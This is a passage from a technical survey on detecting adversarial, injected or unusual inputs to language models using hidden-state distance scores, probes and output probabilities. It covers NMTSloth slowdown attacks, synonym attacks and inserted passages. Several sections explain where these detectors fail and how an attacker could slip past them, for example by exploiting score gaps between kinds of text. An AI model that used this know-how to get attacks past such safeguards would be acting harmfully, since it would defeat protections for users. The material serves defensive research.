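The implementation weakens the case for the cellwise version. Zhang and colleagues shorten each vector with a random projection before fitting anything, so every new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones. One corrupted value in the original vector then affects every coordinate of the shortened one, leaving no single bad cell to remove.

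The framework has no results on adversarial text, and the only adversarial inputs Zhang and colleagues tested were images. It matched or beat earlier methods in the easier settings, such as simple attacks on a ten-class dataset. It did worse than an older Mahalanobis detector against stronger attacks on a 100-class dataset, probably because the joint covariance estimate became unstable.

The text experiments covered problems other than adversarial text. With RoBERTa vectors, the casewise version separated human writing from GPT-5.4's with an AUROC of 0.969. The cellwise version reached 0.751 on hallucinations (false statements in generated text). Both versions were only about 59% accurate at telling watermarked from unwatermarked output. The strong GPT-5.4 result does not show that the method would detect a few altered words, because in that test the whole text came from a different writer.

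### When the attack stays inside

The scores make different assumptions about how the hidden states of benign texts are distributed. Suppose half of a translator's benign texts are news stories whose values on one coordinate cluster tightly around −5, and the other half are medical leaflets whose values cluster around 5. An attacked text has a value of 0, which no benign text is near.

The benign texts form two equal clusters on either side of 0, so a single Gaussian fitted to them has its centre at 0 and a variance of about 25. The attacked text lies at 0 and gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, which makes it look more normal than a typical benign text, which scores about 1. LAROUSSE also fails if it treats all the texts as one class, because any cut between the clusters has half of the benign texts on each side and the attacked text scores no worse than the others. Both methods work best when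 benign texts form one cloud around a centre. The Mahalanobis score, RDE and the joint fit within each class also need that cloud to be roughly elliptical.

Fitting a separate Gaussian to each cluster solves this example. If each has a variance of 0.25, the text at 0 is ten standard deviations from both centres and scores 100. However, this method requires knowing the clusters or finding them first, and a translation model's inputs may not form such distinct clusters.

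Methods based on distances to neighbours can detect a text in the gap without using clusters. The nearest benign text is about 5 away, which MDRE could flag as unusual if the training texts cover both subjects well. LID would also be high, because all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance. However, MDRE can mistake rare but harmless texts for attacks, since they may also have no close neighbours. LID can miss an attack that moves a text far away but leaves the relative spacing of its neighbours unchanged.

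None of these methods works well if the attacked text lands at 5, among the medical leaflets, and looks ordinary in every other coordinate. It is close to a centre, it has close neighbours with normal spacing, and it falls on the crowded side of most cuts. The text would still look normal with a better covariance estimate. If attacks shift the hidden states in a consistent direction within the benign cloud, finding that direction requires a probe trained on examples of attacks.

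## Unusual inputs compared with manipulated inputs

Distance scores have worked well on encoder-decoder models, but mostly in tests on out-of-distribution (OOD) text, meaning text unlike the data used to fit the model or the detector. Some results are close to perfect, which might suggest that the same scores would also catch attacks.

For a model that summarises BBC news articles, an ordinary chat transcript is unusual but not manipulated. If an attacker replaces three words in a BBC article with synonyms, the input is manipulated but still reads like a BBC article. An article that ends in a string of gibberish generated by an automated search is both unusual and manipulated. A detector of unusual text will probably flag the transcript and the gibberish but miss the synonyms.

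The AUROC also depends on how much the inputs change the score. If chat transcripts raise a normally distributed score by three standard deviations and synonym swaps raise it by 0.3, the AUROC is about 0.98 for the transcripts and about 0.58 for the swaps. The AUROC for the swaps can't be worked out from the AUROC for the transcripts.

### Text from an unfamiliar source

Ren and colleagues tested the encoder and decoder states of PEGASUS, a summariser, after fine-tuning it on XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries). They fitted one Gaussian to the states of 10,000 XSum examples and, for the relative Mahalanobis score, a second to those of 10,000 web documents. They then measured how well the scores distinguished XSum articles from other kinds of text, and compared them with perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output a low probability. The table shows AUROCs.

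| Unusual text | Encoder: plain | Encoder: relative | Decoder: plain | Decoder: relative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.424 |
| Newsroom (news) | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 | 0.665 |
| Reddit TIFU (personal stories) | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| ForumSum (forum threads) | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.800 |
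| SAMSum (chats) | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.851 |

The relative score was almost perfect on stories and conversations. Perplexity was much less reliable. It did worse than guessing on CNN/Daily Mail because the model usually assigned those articles lower perplexity than BBC ones.

A summarization model's confidence can be misplaced. When given an article about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police, one model wrote only "All images are copyrighted." In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that this sentence was the reference summary for 39 XSum training articles. They suggest that the model falls back on common training outputs when its input is strange.

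The decoder's advantage in summarisation comes from the two news collections. The encoder did at least as well on the other three under the relative score. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries look very different from the human-written summaries that define normal decoder states.

For translation, they trained an English-to-French Transformer and used 100,000 examples for each Gaussian. The relative score on encoder states reached 0.80 to 0.87 on news and online discussions of news, 0.84 on medical text, and 0.94 to 0.97 on Reddit comments, subtitles, computing text and the Koran. With this score, the encoder did better than the decoder on eight of the nine test sets, by at most 0.034. With the plain score, the decoder did better on eight of the nine, for example by 0.794 to 0.668 on Reddit comments. Whether the encoder or the decoder works better therefore depends on the score as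 well as the task.

Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to distinguish XSum articles from web documents by their encoder states. On CNN/Daily Mail, which they had not used for training, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the relative score. The encoder states contained a clear difference that the distance scores only partly captured.

A high AUROC can also have a trivial cause. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted Mahalanobis scores to mBART, BART and T5. In English-to-German translation with mBART, the encoder score separated speech transcripts from news with an AUROC of 1.00. The transcripts shown in the paper are all in capital letters, such as "NO ITS NOT TOO SOON", so a rule that counts capitals would probably have done as well. On Reddit comments, the same score had an AUROC of 0.75.

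### Unusual text that the model handles well

Legal text was the exception in the translation test. The relative score gave it an AUROC of 0.389 on encoder states and 0.355 on decoder states, so the detector usually rated legal sentences as more normal than held-out sentences from the translator's training source.

The detector was arguably right, because the legal text was familiar to this model even though it came from a separate dataset. In samples of equal size, 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal text also appeared in the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out sentences. The model also translated legal text better than any other test set, with a BLEURT score (an automatic quality rating from 0 to 1) of 0.781, compared with 0.674 for held-out text.

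The plain score on encoder states was 0.511, close to chance, so legal sentences were about as far from the training centre as held-out ones. The relative score subtracts the distance to general web text. It fell below 0.5, probably because legal sentences are farther from general web text than held-out ones.

An attacker could exploit a difference in typical detector scores between kinds of text. Suppose news sentences score 0 on average, legal sentences score −2, and the detector flags anything above 2. An attack that adds 3 to the score would raise an average news sentence to 3, which is flagged, but an average legal sentence only to 1, which is not.

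Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, measured how rejecting unusual text affects translation quality. They used small encoder-decoder translators, each built for one pair of languages, and set every threshold to reject about 20% of familiar text. Text from other subject areas, such as medicine and parliamentary debates, had an average BLEU of 43.3, not far below the 46.9 for familiar text. A detector using the Mahalanobis score on encoder states rejected 62.7% of this text. The text it kept had a BLEU of 43.1, so the rejected translations were about as good as the rest.

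Ren and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared scores with human ratings of summaries. Across four datasets, the encoder's relative score had a rank correlation of 0.336 with quality, on a scale from −1 to 1. Within XSum, the correlation was only 0.015. The score could identify which collection an article came from, but it was almost no help in finding the bad summaries within a collection. An attack detector has to work within a collection, which is harder, because an attacked BBC article and its original come from the same one.

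### Shuffled words

Random corruption is closer to an attack because somebody has altered the text. Vazhentsev and colleagues shuffled the tokens of normal inputs, which keeps the vocabulary and topic the same. Shuffling reduced average BLEU from 31.0 to 6.9 in English-to-Russian translation and from 30.9 to 8.6 in English-to-German. The table shows how well several scores separated shuffled from normal text. RDE is the robust version of the Mahalanobis score, and the last column uses the length-adjusted probability of the output.

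| Task | Encoder: Mahalanobis | Encoder: RDE | Decoder: Mahalanobis | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian, mBART | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| English to German, mBART | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| BBC summaries, BART | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Email subject lines, BART | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Simple factual questions, T5 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

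The Mahalanobis score on encoder states performs very well throughout. Shuffling comes closest to manipulation of all the tests on encoder-decoder models in this group, but it is not an attack. It disturbs almost every token, and nobody searches for the order that does the most harm while looking normal. It also destroys the meaning of the source. Michel and colleagues require an attack to preserve that meaning, so by their standard a bad translation of a shuffled sentence is little evidence of a flaw in the model.

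RDE performed poorly whenever BBC articles were the normal text. Its AUROC on encoder states was 0.58 for film reviews, 0.66 for debate arguments and 0.80 for emails, while the plain Mahalanobis score reached 0.87, 0.98 and 0.99. BBC articles cover many subjects, so the coordinates that RDE keeps may mostly reflect topic rather than what distinguishes a news article from a review.

Across all tasks and test sets, RDE beat the plain score on encoder states in only 3 of 30 comparisons. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on attacked text classifiers, RDE was nearly always ahead. The models, tasks and implementations also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, is due to the attacks. It is still a good reason not to choose an attack detector by its results on unusual text.

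### Foreign passages in a normal document

An injected instruction leaves most of a document untouched, so the detector has to find a small abnormal part. Krishna and colleagues studied a harmless version of this problem. They inserted lines of code, emoji, web addresses or random sentences between the sentences of news articles, chats and Reddit stories, then tried to locate the insertions from PEGASUS encoder states.

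The tests compared three ways of using the relative Mahalanobis score. The first averages the states within each sentence and compares the result with Gaussians fitted to single sentences. The second removes one sentence at a time, as Ren and colleagues did, and the third removes one token at a time. A further baseline used GPT-2, a decoder-only model, to find sentences that were improbable given the preceding text. Half of the tokens were inserted, and the AUROC measures how well each method identified them.

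| Inserted material | Sentence average | Remove a sentence | Remove a token | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Emoji | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Random sentences | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Web addresses | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The result for random sentences is the most encouraging for detecting injected instructions, because each inserted sentence was ordinary English that was out of place. However, the random sentences and web addresses came from C4, a large collection of web text that Krishna and colleagues also used to fit the background Gaussian. The relative score rises when a passage is close to the background and far from normal articles, so the test suited the method. Instructions written in the style of the surrounding article would be harder to detect.

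The insertions also changed the states of the original tokens through self-attention. When Krishna and colleagues added code to BBC articles, the scores of the untouched tokens rose too. These higher scores make the boundary of the inserted passage harder to locate, although they might make it easier to notice that something is wrong with the document.

In a further experiment, the encoder read the whole text, and the states of the inserted tokens were then deleted before the decoder could use them. Summaries usually improved but did not fully recover, and in some tests on Reddit stories they got worse. A system that removes a suspicious passage should therefore run the encoder again on the cleaned text.

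Krishna and colleagues filtered out noise by deleting every sentence that scored above the 99th percentile of clean sentences. They measured summary quality with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Adding random sentences to BBC articles lowered the 200-million-parameter model's score from 35.2 to 26.3, and filtering raised it to 32.3. For CNN/Daily Mail articles with added code, filtering lowered the score further, from 26.3 to 25.4. Quality usually fell if more than about 30% of the deleted text was genuine, even when the filter found nearly all of the noise.

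### Output probabilities as a rival signal

Besides hidden states, a detector can use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible output tokens. Some commercial services provide these probabilities without giving access to hidden states.

A model's confidence is not a reliable sign of normal input if the model can respond to unusual input with something easy to generate, such as a copy. In English-to-German translation, mBART copied the shuffled input "just timees did in Hind They so as.d emerge" unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured an uncertainty of 0.17 from the output probability, but 0.94 from the Mahalanobis score on encoder states. The model often copied French sentences too, and the output-probability score had an AUROC of 0.33 for detecting French input.

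Ensembles are supposed to help by measuring disagreement between several models. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, separate uncertainty about the task from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge. Suppose two models both give a 50% chance to each of two valid translations. They agree, so the uncertainty lies in the task. If each model is instead certain of a different translation, their average is also 50% for each, but the disagreement suggests that the input is unfamiliar. In symbols, the uncertainty from lack of knowledge is

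$$I = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $p_m$ is the distribution from model $m$ and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. In the example, $I$ is 0 when the models agree and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when they disagree.

Ensemble disagreement can fail badly at detecting unusual inputs. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave Russian questions to a T5 model used for answering English questions. A token-level version of the disagreement measure had an AUROC of 0.07, so the ensemble members nearly always agreed more on the Russian questions than on the English ones. The Mahalanobis score on encoder states had an AUROC of 1.00.

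Darrin and colleagues got much better results by using the whole distribution over possible tokens. If $p_t$ is the distribution at output step $t$ and $u$ gives every token the same probability, the simpler version of RAINPROOF computes

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_\alpha(p_t \,\|\, u), \qquad D_\alpha(p \,\|\, u) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{u_i^{\alpha-1}}$$

Here $T$ is the output length, and $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far a distribution is from uniform. With a vocabulary of four tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a divergence of 0.88, while 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.23. A small $\alpha$ gives more weight to the many unlikely tokens, which perplexity ignores.

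The other version of RAINPROOF averages the model's next-token probability distributions over the output and compares the result with the same averages for familiar texts. The score is the divergence from the closest one, so the detector needs no assumption about whether unusual text makes the model more or less confident.

When translation models were given text in an unfamiliar language, whether or not it was close to the one they were trained on, the simpler version of RAINPROOF reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the Mahalanobis score on encoder states. For unfamiliar subject areas, the two versions of RAINPROOF reached 0.85 and 0.86, and Mahalanobis reached 0.78. Catching 95% of the texts from unfamiliar subject areas also meant flagging at least half of the familiar texts. The RAINPROOF version that uses familiar texts for comparison also rejected many good translations,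 and the average BLEU of the unfamiliar texts it kept fell from 43.3 to 37.4.

Darrin and colleagues attribute the weaker Mahalanobis results to how the encoder states of familiar text are distributed. In their PCA plots, these states form several clusters, which a single Gaussian describes badly, as in the example with news stories and medical leaflets.

These results leave open whether output probabilities are better than hidden states. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested average entropy, which uses the whole distribution and closely resembles the simpler RAINPROOF score. For French input, its AUROC was 0.83 with the English-to-Russian model but 0.28 with the English-to-German one, so the direction of the signal can evidently change from one fine-tuned model to another. Both studies used unusual text rather than attacks, so neither tested whether an attacker could keep the output probabilities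 normal.

### A direct comparison on classifiers

In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022), Chiang and Lee tested the same models on unfamiliar and attacked text. The models were encoder-only classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews or news topics. The unfamiliar text came from other datasets, and the attacked text consisted only of successful synonym attacks from the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues. Most tests used 500 texts of each kind, and no attacked text appeared alongside its original.

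The researchers first measured how similar each text's weighted word counts were to the average of the training data. By this measure, attacked texts looked much like normal ones, because the attacks had changed fewer than a quarter of the words. Unfamiliar texts were usually less similar to the training data, but film reviews were sometimes closer to the average news item than real news items were.

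They then fitted Gaussians to the hidden states at each of the 12 layers. Unfamiliar text already stood out at the first layer, and the second layer worked best for detecting it, with a worst-case AUROC of about 0.85. Attacked text was almost indistinguishable from normal text in the early layers and began to stand out only around the tenth. The last layer was usually best for detecting it, with an AUROC of at least 0.8 for most TextFooler and PWWS attacks and at least 0.7 for BAE.

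This result shows that a detector using the second layer can be excellent at spotting unfamiliar text and nearly useless against synonym attacks. Chiang and Lee rely on this difference in the first stage of their own detector, which uses the second layer to remove unfamiliar text and counts attacked text as normal.

The second stage uses the classifier's highest label probability. This was usually near 1 for normal texts, while for attacked texts it was spread from near 1 down to an even split between the labels. With BERT, this gave an AUROC of 0.98 for TextFooler attacks on long film reviews but 0.75 for BAE attacks on short ones. The probability generally worked better than the last layer's hidden states, and using it requires no Gaussian. The classifier could have high or low confidence on unfamiliar text, so the first stage has to remove that text.

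To test the full method, Chiang and Lee set both thresholds using only normal text, then sorted texts into normal, unfamiliar and attacked. With BERT and 500 texts of each kind, accuracy ranged from 53% to 91%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Another test reached 92%, but it included only 40 attacked texts, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on the other two groups.

The confidence signal would probably weaken against the extended attacks of Yoo and colleagues, which continue until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

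### What might carry over to an encoder-decoder

Early and late layers may differ because synonym attacks use ordinary words, which produce fairly ordinary states in the early layers. The late signal probably comes from attacked inputs whose states fall between a classifier's classes. A translation model has no such classes, so its last encoder layer may not show this signal. An equivalent signal could appear in the decoder, where the model generates its output, or it may not exist.

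Other attacks may look more like unusual text than well-chosen synonyms do. Deliberate misspellings could affect the early encoder layers, but so could accidental ones. Injected instructions may stand out because they don't belong in the document, much like the random sentences in PEGASUS. Success at detecting unusual text is therefore at least some evidence that these attacks can be detected, but almost no evidence that synonym attacks can be.

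The encoder-decoder results also come from older models. Researchers would need to repeat the layer-by-layer tests on newer ones such as T5Gemma and T5Gemma 2, since the best layer and the best half of the model probably vary by design.

A useful experiment would give one translation model familiar and unfamiliar sentences, each in an original and an attacked version. Comparing attacked sentences with other originals from the same source would show whether the score responds to manipulation when the subject stays the same. Comparing attacked familiar sentences with unfamiliar originals would show whether the score distinguishes manipulated text from text that is only unusual.

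A detector that separates attacked text from familiar originals could still fail to separate it from unfamiliar originals. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for familiar originals, 1 for their attacked versions and 3 for unfamiliar originals. The detector separates attacked text from familiar originals with an AUROC of 0.76. But a threshold of 1, which catches half of the attacks, also flags about 98% of the unfamiliar originals.

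## Classifiers trained on hidden states of attacked text

A distance score is fitted only to benign text. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, is also trained on examples of attacks, so it can give more weight to the directions in which attacks shift those states. In the earlier example of a five-standard-deviation shift in one of 768 directions, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 0.67, but a probe that has found the right direction reaches 0.9998. However, training a probe requires examples of attacks, and it may recognise only attacks similar to those.

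### How to train a probe

Researchers run benign and attacked texts through the frozen model and save one vector per text, such as the average of the final encoder states. A linear probe with learned weights $\theta$ and offset $b$ gives each vector $z$ the score $\theta \cdot z + b$ and flags the text if the score is positive.

Logistic regression turns the score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and chooses the weights that make the true labels as probable as possible. A support-vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin on either side. If $y_i$ is 1 for attacked texts and −1 for benign ones, a linear SVM minimises

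$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(\theta \cdot z_i + b)\big)$$

The first term favours a wide margin, and the second penalises texts that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. For example, suppose two benign texts lie at $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and two attacked texts at $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$. With a large enough $C$, the SVM puts the boundary halfway between them, with $\theta = (1,0)$ and $b = -1$. A new text at $(1.5, 7)$ scores 0.5, so the probe flags it. Its extreme second coordinate, which might reflect an unusual topic, does not affect the score.

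A weak signal takes many examples to learn. If attacks shifted one of 768 independent coordinates by one standard deviation, the best possible AUROC would be 0.76. A simple probe that scores texts along the line from the average benign vector to the average attacked one would reach only about 0.66 with 800 training texts of each kind, because of chance differences in the other 767 coordinates. With 8,000 of each, it would reach 0.74. Training on originals and their attacked copies can help as much as this tenfold increase, because their shared content cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. If the two had a correlation of 0.9 in every coordinate, 800 pairs would be enough to reach 0.74.

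The researcher then tests the probe on texts held out of training. All versions of the same original text should be in either the training set or the test set, not split between them. A harder test uses attack methods or kinds of text that were absent from the training set. Researchers use the same method on chat models, and one baseline in *SALLIE* is a logistic regression on the last token's state at a single layer.

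### Catching inputs that slow a translator down

The most direct test on encoder-decoder models comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues' *NMTSloth* (2022), an earlier version of the work on attacks that keep a model generating. They attacked three public translation models, from Google (T5), AllenAI and Helsinki-NLP. Their program uses the model's gradients to find small edits that delay the end marker. It can insert a character, change a token, or replace a word while preserving the sentence's structure.

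In one case, Chen and colleagues ran T5 on a phone and translated an English news sentence 300 times, with and without an opening bracket added before the word "size". The edited version used 30% of the battery, while the original used less than 1%.

Their detector is an SVM that reads the encoder's output, so it can reject a sentence before generation starts. They took 1,000 original sentences and 1,000 attacked ones for each type of edit, trained the SVM on a random 80%, and tested it on the rest. The table shows its accuracy.

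| Model | Character edits | Token edits | Structure-preserving edits | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| AllenAI | 100% | 100% | 87.00% | 98.00% |
| T5 | 99.97% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |

The detector added less than 1% overhead to translating a normal sentence. In the worst case, the AUROC was still 0.983. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to about 93% accuracy at the best threshold, so a badly placed threshold may have been part of the problem.

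Some of the reported accuracies are more precise than the test allows. For a single type of edit, 20% of the data is 400 sentences, so one mistake would lower the accuracy to 99.75%. A result such as 99.97% must come from averaging many runs, or from more sentences than Chen and colleagues describe. They also do not say how they turned a varying number of token states into the fixed-length vector that an SVM needs.

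They do not say whether they kept each original on the same side of the split as its attacked copies. If they did not, this probably did not inflate the accuracy in the tests with one type of edit, because a classifier that matched an attacked sentence to its original would give it the wrong label. Inflation is more likely in the mixed test, because two attacked versions of a sentence could be in the training set and the third in the test set.

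A bigger limitation is that the training and test attacks came from the same program. The SVM had seen hundreds of examples of every type of edit it had to detect, including in the mixed test. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect an attack that works differently.

The SVM may also be detecting the edit rather than the slowdown. An average of 68.9% of the edits slowed the translators by a fairly strict measure, which compares the extra output with the usual variation for sentences of the same length. Chen and colleagues appear to have used one edited sentence per original in the detector test, whether or not it slowed the model. If so, the SVM also flagged many edits that did little harm.

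Chen and colleagues point out that their one-character edits resemble ordinary typos, but their benign set contained only unedited sentences, so a harmless typo might set off the detector as reliably as an attack. They could have checked this with sentences from the four older testing methods they used for comparison, which alter the input but rarely slow the model much.

Misspellings are unlikely to fully explain the SVM's results, though. The structure-preserving edits are designed to avoid spelling and grammar mistakes, and the SVM still caught nearly all of them on two of the three translators.

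### The same detector on more models

Feng and colleagues extended the test to nine models, seven of them encoder-decoders. The results for the original three translators are unchanged. On three more translators, the detector was at least 98.5% accurate against gradient-guided edits.

Attacks on FLAN-T5 were harder to detect. Accuracy was 83.65% for character edits (AUROC 0.894), 91.0% for token edits (0.914) and 90.5% for structure-preserving edits (0.940). If the scores for benign and attacked inputs were normally distributed with equal variance, then at an AUROC of 0.894, a threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs would catch only about 29% of attacks.

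Feng and colleagues also made attacks without access to the model's gradients, by testing which tokens mattered most and editing those. On FLAN-T5, the detector caught these attacks perfectly. It is unclear why it did better on them than on gradient-guided attacks, since the other encoder-decoders show no such gap, but the gradient-guided search may have found subtler edits on FLAN-T5.

Their detector uses "the hidden layer", but the description does not specify which layer or whether it is in the encoder or the decoder. The other two models, LaMini-GPT and CodeGen, are decoder-only. The extension therefore adds evidence that hidden states reveal these attacks, but it doesn't show whether to use the encoder's or the decoder's hidden states in an encoder-decoder model.

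### What an attack leaves behind in a text classifier

*Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (Raina and Gales, 2022), which studies the encoder-only models BERT and ELECTRA, offers a possible explanation for such high accuracy. A classifier compresses the information it needs into the top few PCA directions of its hidden state, so an attack has to change the state along these directions to change the answer. Raina and Gales argue that the attack also disturbs other directions as a side effect, and they call this change the residue.

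They expected to find the residue in the middle of the PCA ranking, because the encoder would flatten almost everything in the lowest-variance directions. To test this on a dataset of Twitter messages, they retrained the probe on only five consecutive PCA directions at a time. The classifier worked best with the top directions, while the probe worked best with roughly the fifth to the tenth, which have less variance than the top few but far more than most of the 768.

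Raina and Gales plotted the average size of each component, ignoring its sign, and found larger values for attacked text. Larger values alone would not let a linear probe work. If benign texts had values of −1 and 1 in some direction and attacked texts had values of −5 and 5, no single threshold would separate them. The probe's success is better evidence because it shows that the attacks push the states in a fairly consistent direction.

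The probe was a logistic regression with 769 parameters. Its input was the final state of the special first token that the classifier uses. In four datasets, the attack replaced a fixed number of words with synonyms. In the fifth, a spoken English test, it added the same three words to the end of every answer to raise the candidate's score.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks flagged). The test sets had equal numbers of original and attacked texts, so flagging every text would score 0.67. The word-frequency method replaces rare words with common ones and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes.

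| Dataset and attack | Probe | Word frequency | Mahalanobis | Model uncertainty | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 25 synonyms | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Twitter, 6 synonyms | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| AG News, 40 synonyms | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| DBpedia, 25 synonyms | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Speaking test, 3 added words | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

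The probe has the best F1 score on four of the five datasets, and perplexity is practically useless. Each score is the highest over all thresholds, so a detector with a threshold fixed in advance would do somewhat worse.

Some of the attacks were also easy to detect. AG News items are typically about 40 words long, so an attack with 40 replacements can rewrite most of the item. On the speaking test, the probe could have learned to recognise the three added words. The Twitter result, with six replacements, is probably a better guide to subtle attacks. On Twitter, a probe trained on synonym swaps still had an F1 of 0.81 on messages with three words added at the end, compared with 0.84 on the swaps themselves.

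### Why images are different

Raina and Gales expected the residue to be large in text because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. An image attack can adjust every pixel slightly, but replacing a word changes its input vector to that of another word.

They tested this with an attack on the Twitter classifier that changed the words' input vectors directly instead of choosing new words. The attack fooled the classifier 73% of the time, compared with 77% for synonyms, but the total change to the input vectors was only about a tenth as large. The probe's F1 fell to 0.67, no better than flagging everything.

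Images showed the same pattern. The probe scored 0.68 against small continuous changes to photographs. Raina and Gales then reduced the images to four brightness levels, so that an attacker had to change a pixel by a large step. The probe then scored 0.78 with 200 altered pixels and 0.84 with 400. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.70 and 0.72 on the same images, but beat the probe against continuous changes. The size of the smallest possible change therefore seems to matter more than whether the input is text.

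This explanation should partly apply to encoder-decoder models, because their attackers also have to change whole characters or tokens. The argument about compression is less likely to apply. A sentiment classifier can discard almost everything except whether a review is positive, but a translation model's encoder has to preserve names, numbers, tenses and much else. The encoder may therefore use many more directions in its hidden states, leaving fewer in which an attack would stand out.

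### Masking words to see how far the vector moves

A detector can also disturb a text on purpose and measure how its hidden states respond. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, did this with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both encoder-only. GPS first averages the final token states into a pooled vector $e$. It then ranks the words by how strongly they affect the classifier's loss, replaces one of the top 20 with a mask token, and computes a new pooled vector $\tilde{e}_k$. The sensitivity to word $k$ is the cosine distance

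$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \tilde{e}_k}{\|e\|\,\|\tilde{e}_k\|}$$

GPS restores the word and repeats this for the others. A small recurrent network reads the sensitivities and importance scores in word order and labels the text as benign or attacked.

The idea is that a successful attack leaves a text near a decision boundary, where small changes have large effects. Averaged over the ranking methods, attacked texts had 1.89 times the sensitivity of benign ones. Typical values were about 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for benign ones, which correspond to rotating the pooled vector by about 14 and 10 degrees, so the angles differ by a smaller factor than the sensitivities.

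Masking random words gave nearly the same ratio, 1.88. Attacked text seems to be less stable throughout, not just at the words the attacker changed. Even so, detection worked much better with gradient-based ranking. On IMDB reviews attacked with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to choose replacement words, detection accuracy on DeBERTa was 75.5% with gradients and 60.6% with random words.

This comparison does not show that choosing the right words to mask causes the improvement, because gradient ranking also gives the network the gradient-based importance scores. With random selection, every chosen word has an importance of 1, so the importance column gives the network no useful information. Running GPS with the gradient scores but random masks would help separate the two effects.

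Tuck and Verma tested three datasets, three attacks and two models. Accuracy with gradient ranking averaged about 88.5% over the 18 combinations. It was below 85% for five combinations, all of them with BERT-Attack. The tests left out failed attacks, which are often harder to detect.

GPS kept more than 98% of its performance when it masked five words instead of 50, so it needs only a few extra passes through the model. An encoder-decoder version could repeat just the encoder pass, but it would need to rank words another way or mask them at random. However, a translator has no decision boundary between classes, so the instability might not appear.

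*RTD-Guard* (2026) also masks suspicious words, but it uses the classifier's confidence and needs no hidden states. In its examples, masking the altered words mostly restored confidence in the original label.

### New attacks and new texts

Tuck and Verma also tested their classifiers on attacks that differed from the training attacks. DeepWordBug misspells words, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace them.

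| Training attack | Test attack | F1 on the training attack | F1 on the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.862 |

A detector trained on misspellings fails against BERT-Attack. Its F1 is 0.649, slightly worse than flagging every text would score in a balanced test. A detector trained on BERT-Attack scores lower at first but works on all three attacks. Hard examples are probably better for training, because a detector trained on obvious edits can rely on large disturbances that subtler edits do not cause. The translation detectors could still have this weakness despite their near-perfect scores, because Chen and colleagues did not train on one type of edit and test on another.

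GPS handled changes of dataset better. Its F1 fell only from 0.883 to 0.878 when the dataset changed from Yelp reviews to IMDB, and from 0.902 to 0.855 in the other direction. Changing the model from RoBERTa to DeBERTa lowered F1 from 0.886 to 0.827.

Probes trained directly on hidden states can be much less accurate on a new dataset. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regressions on the average and variance of the activations in each layer of attacked classifiers, mainly to identify the kind of attack. The probes were 75% accurate at distinguishing character edits from word edits, and 78% accurate at telling whether the attacker had tried to keep the language natural. On other datasets, average accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

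The difference may arise because raw hidden states contain a lot of information about topic and style, which a probe can confuse with signs of an attack. GPS compares each text with a masked version of itself, so much of that information cancels out. The studies also had different goals, so this is only a plausible explanation.

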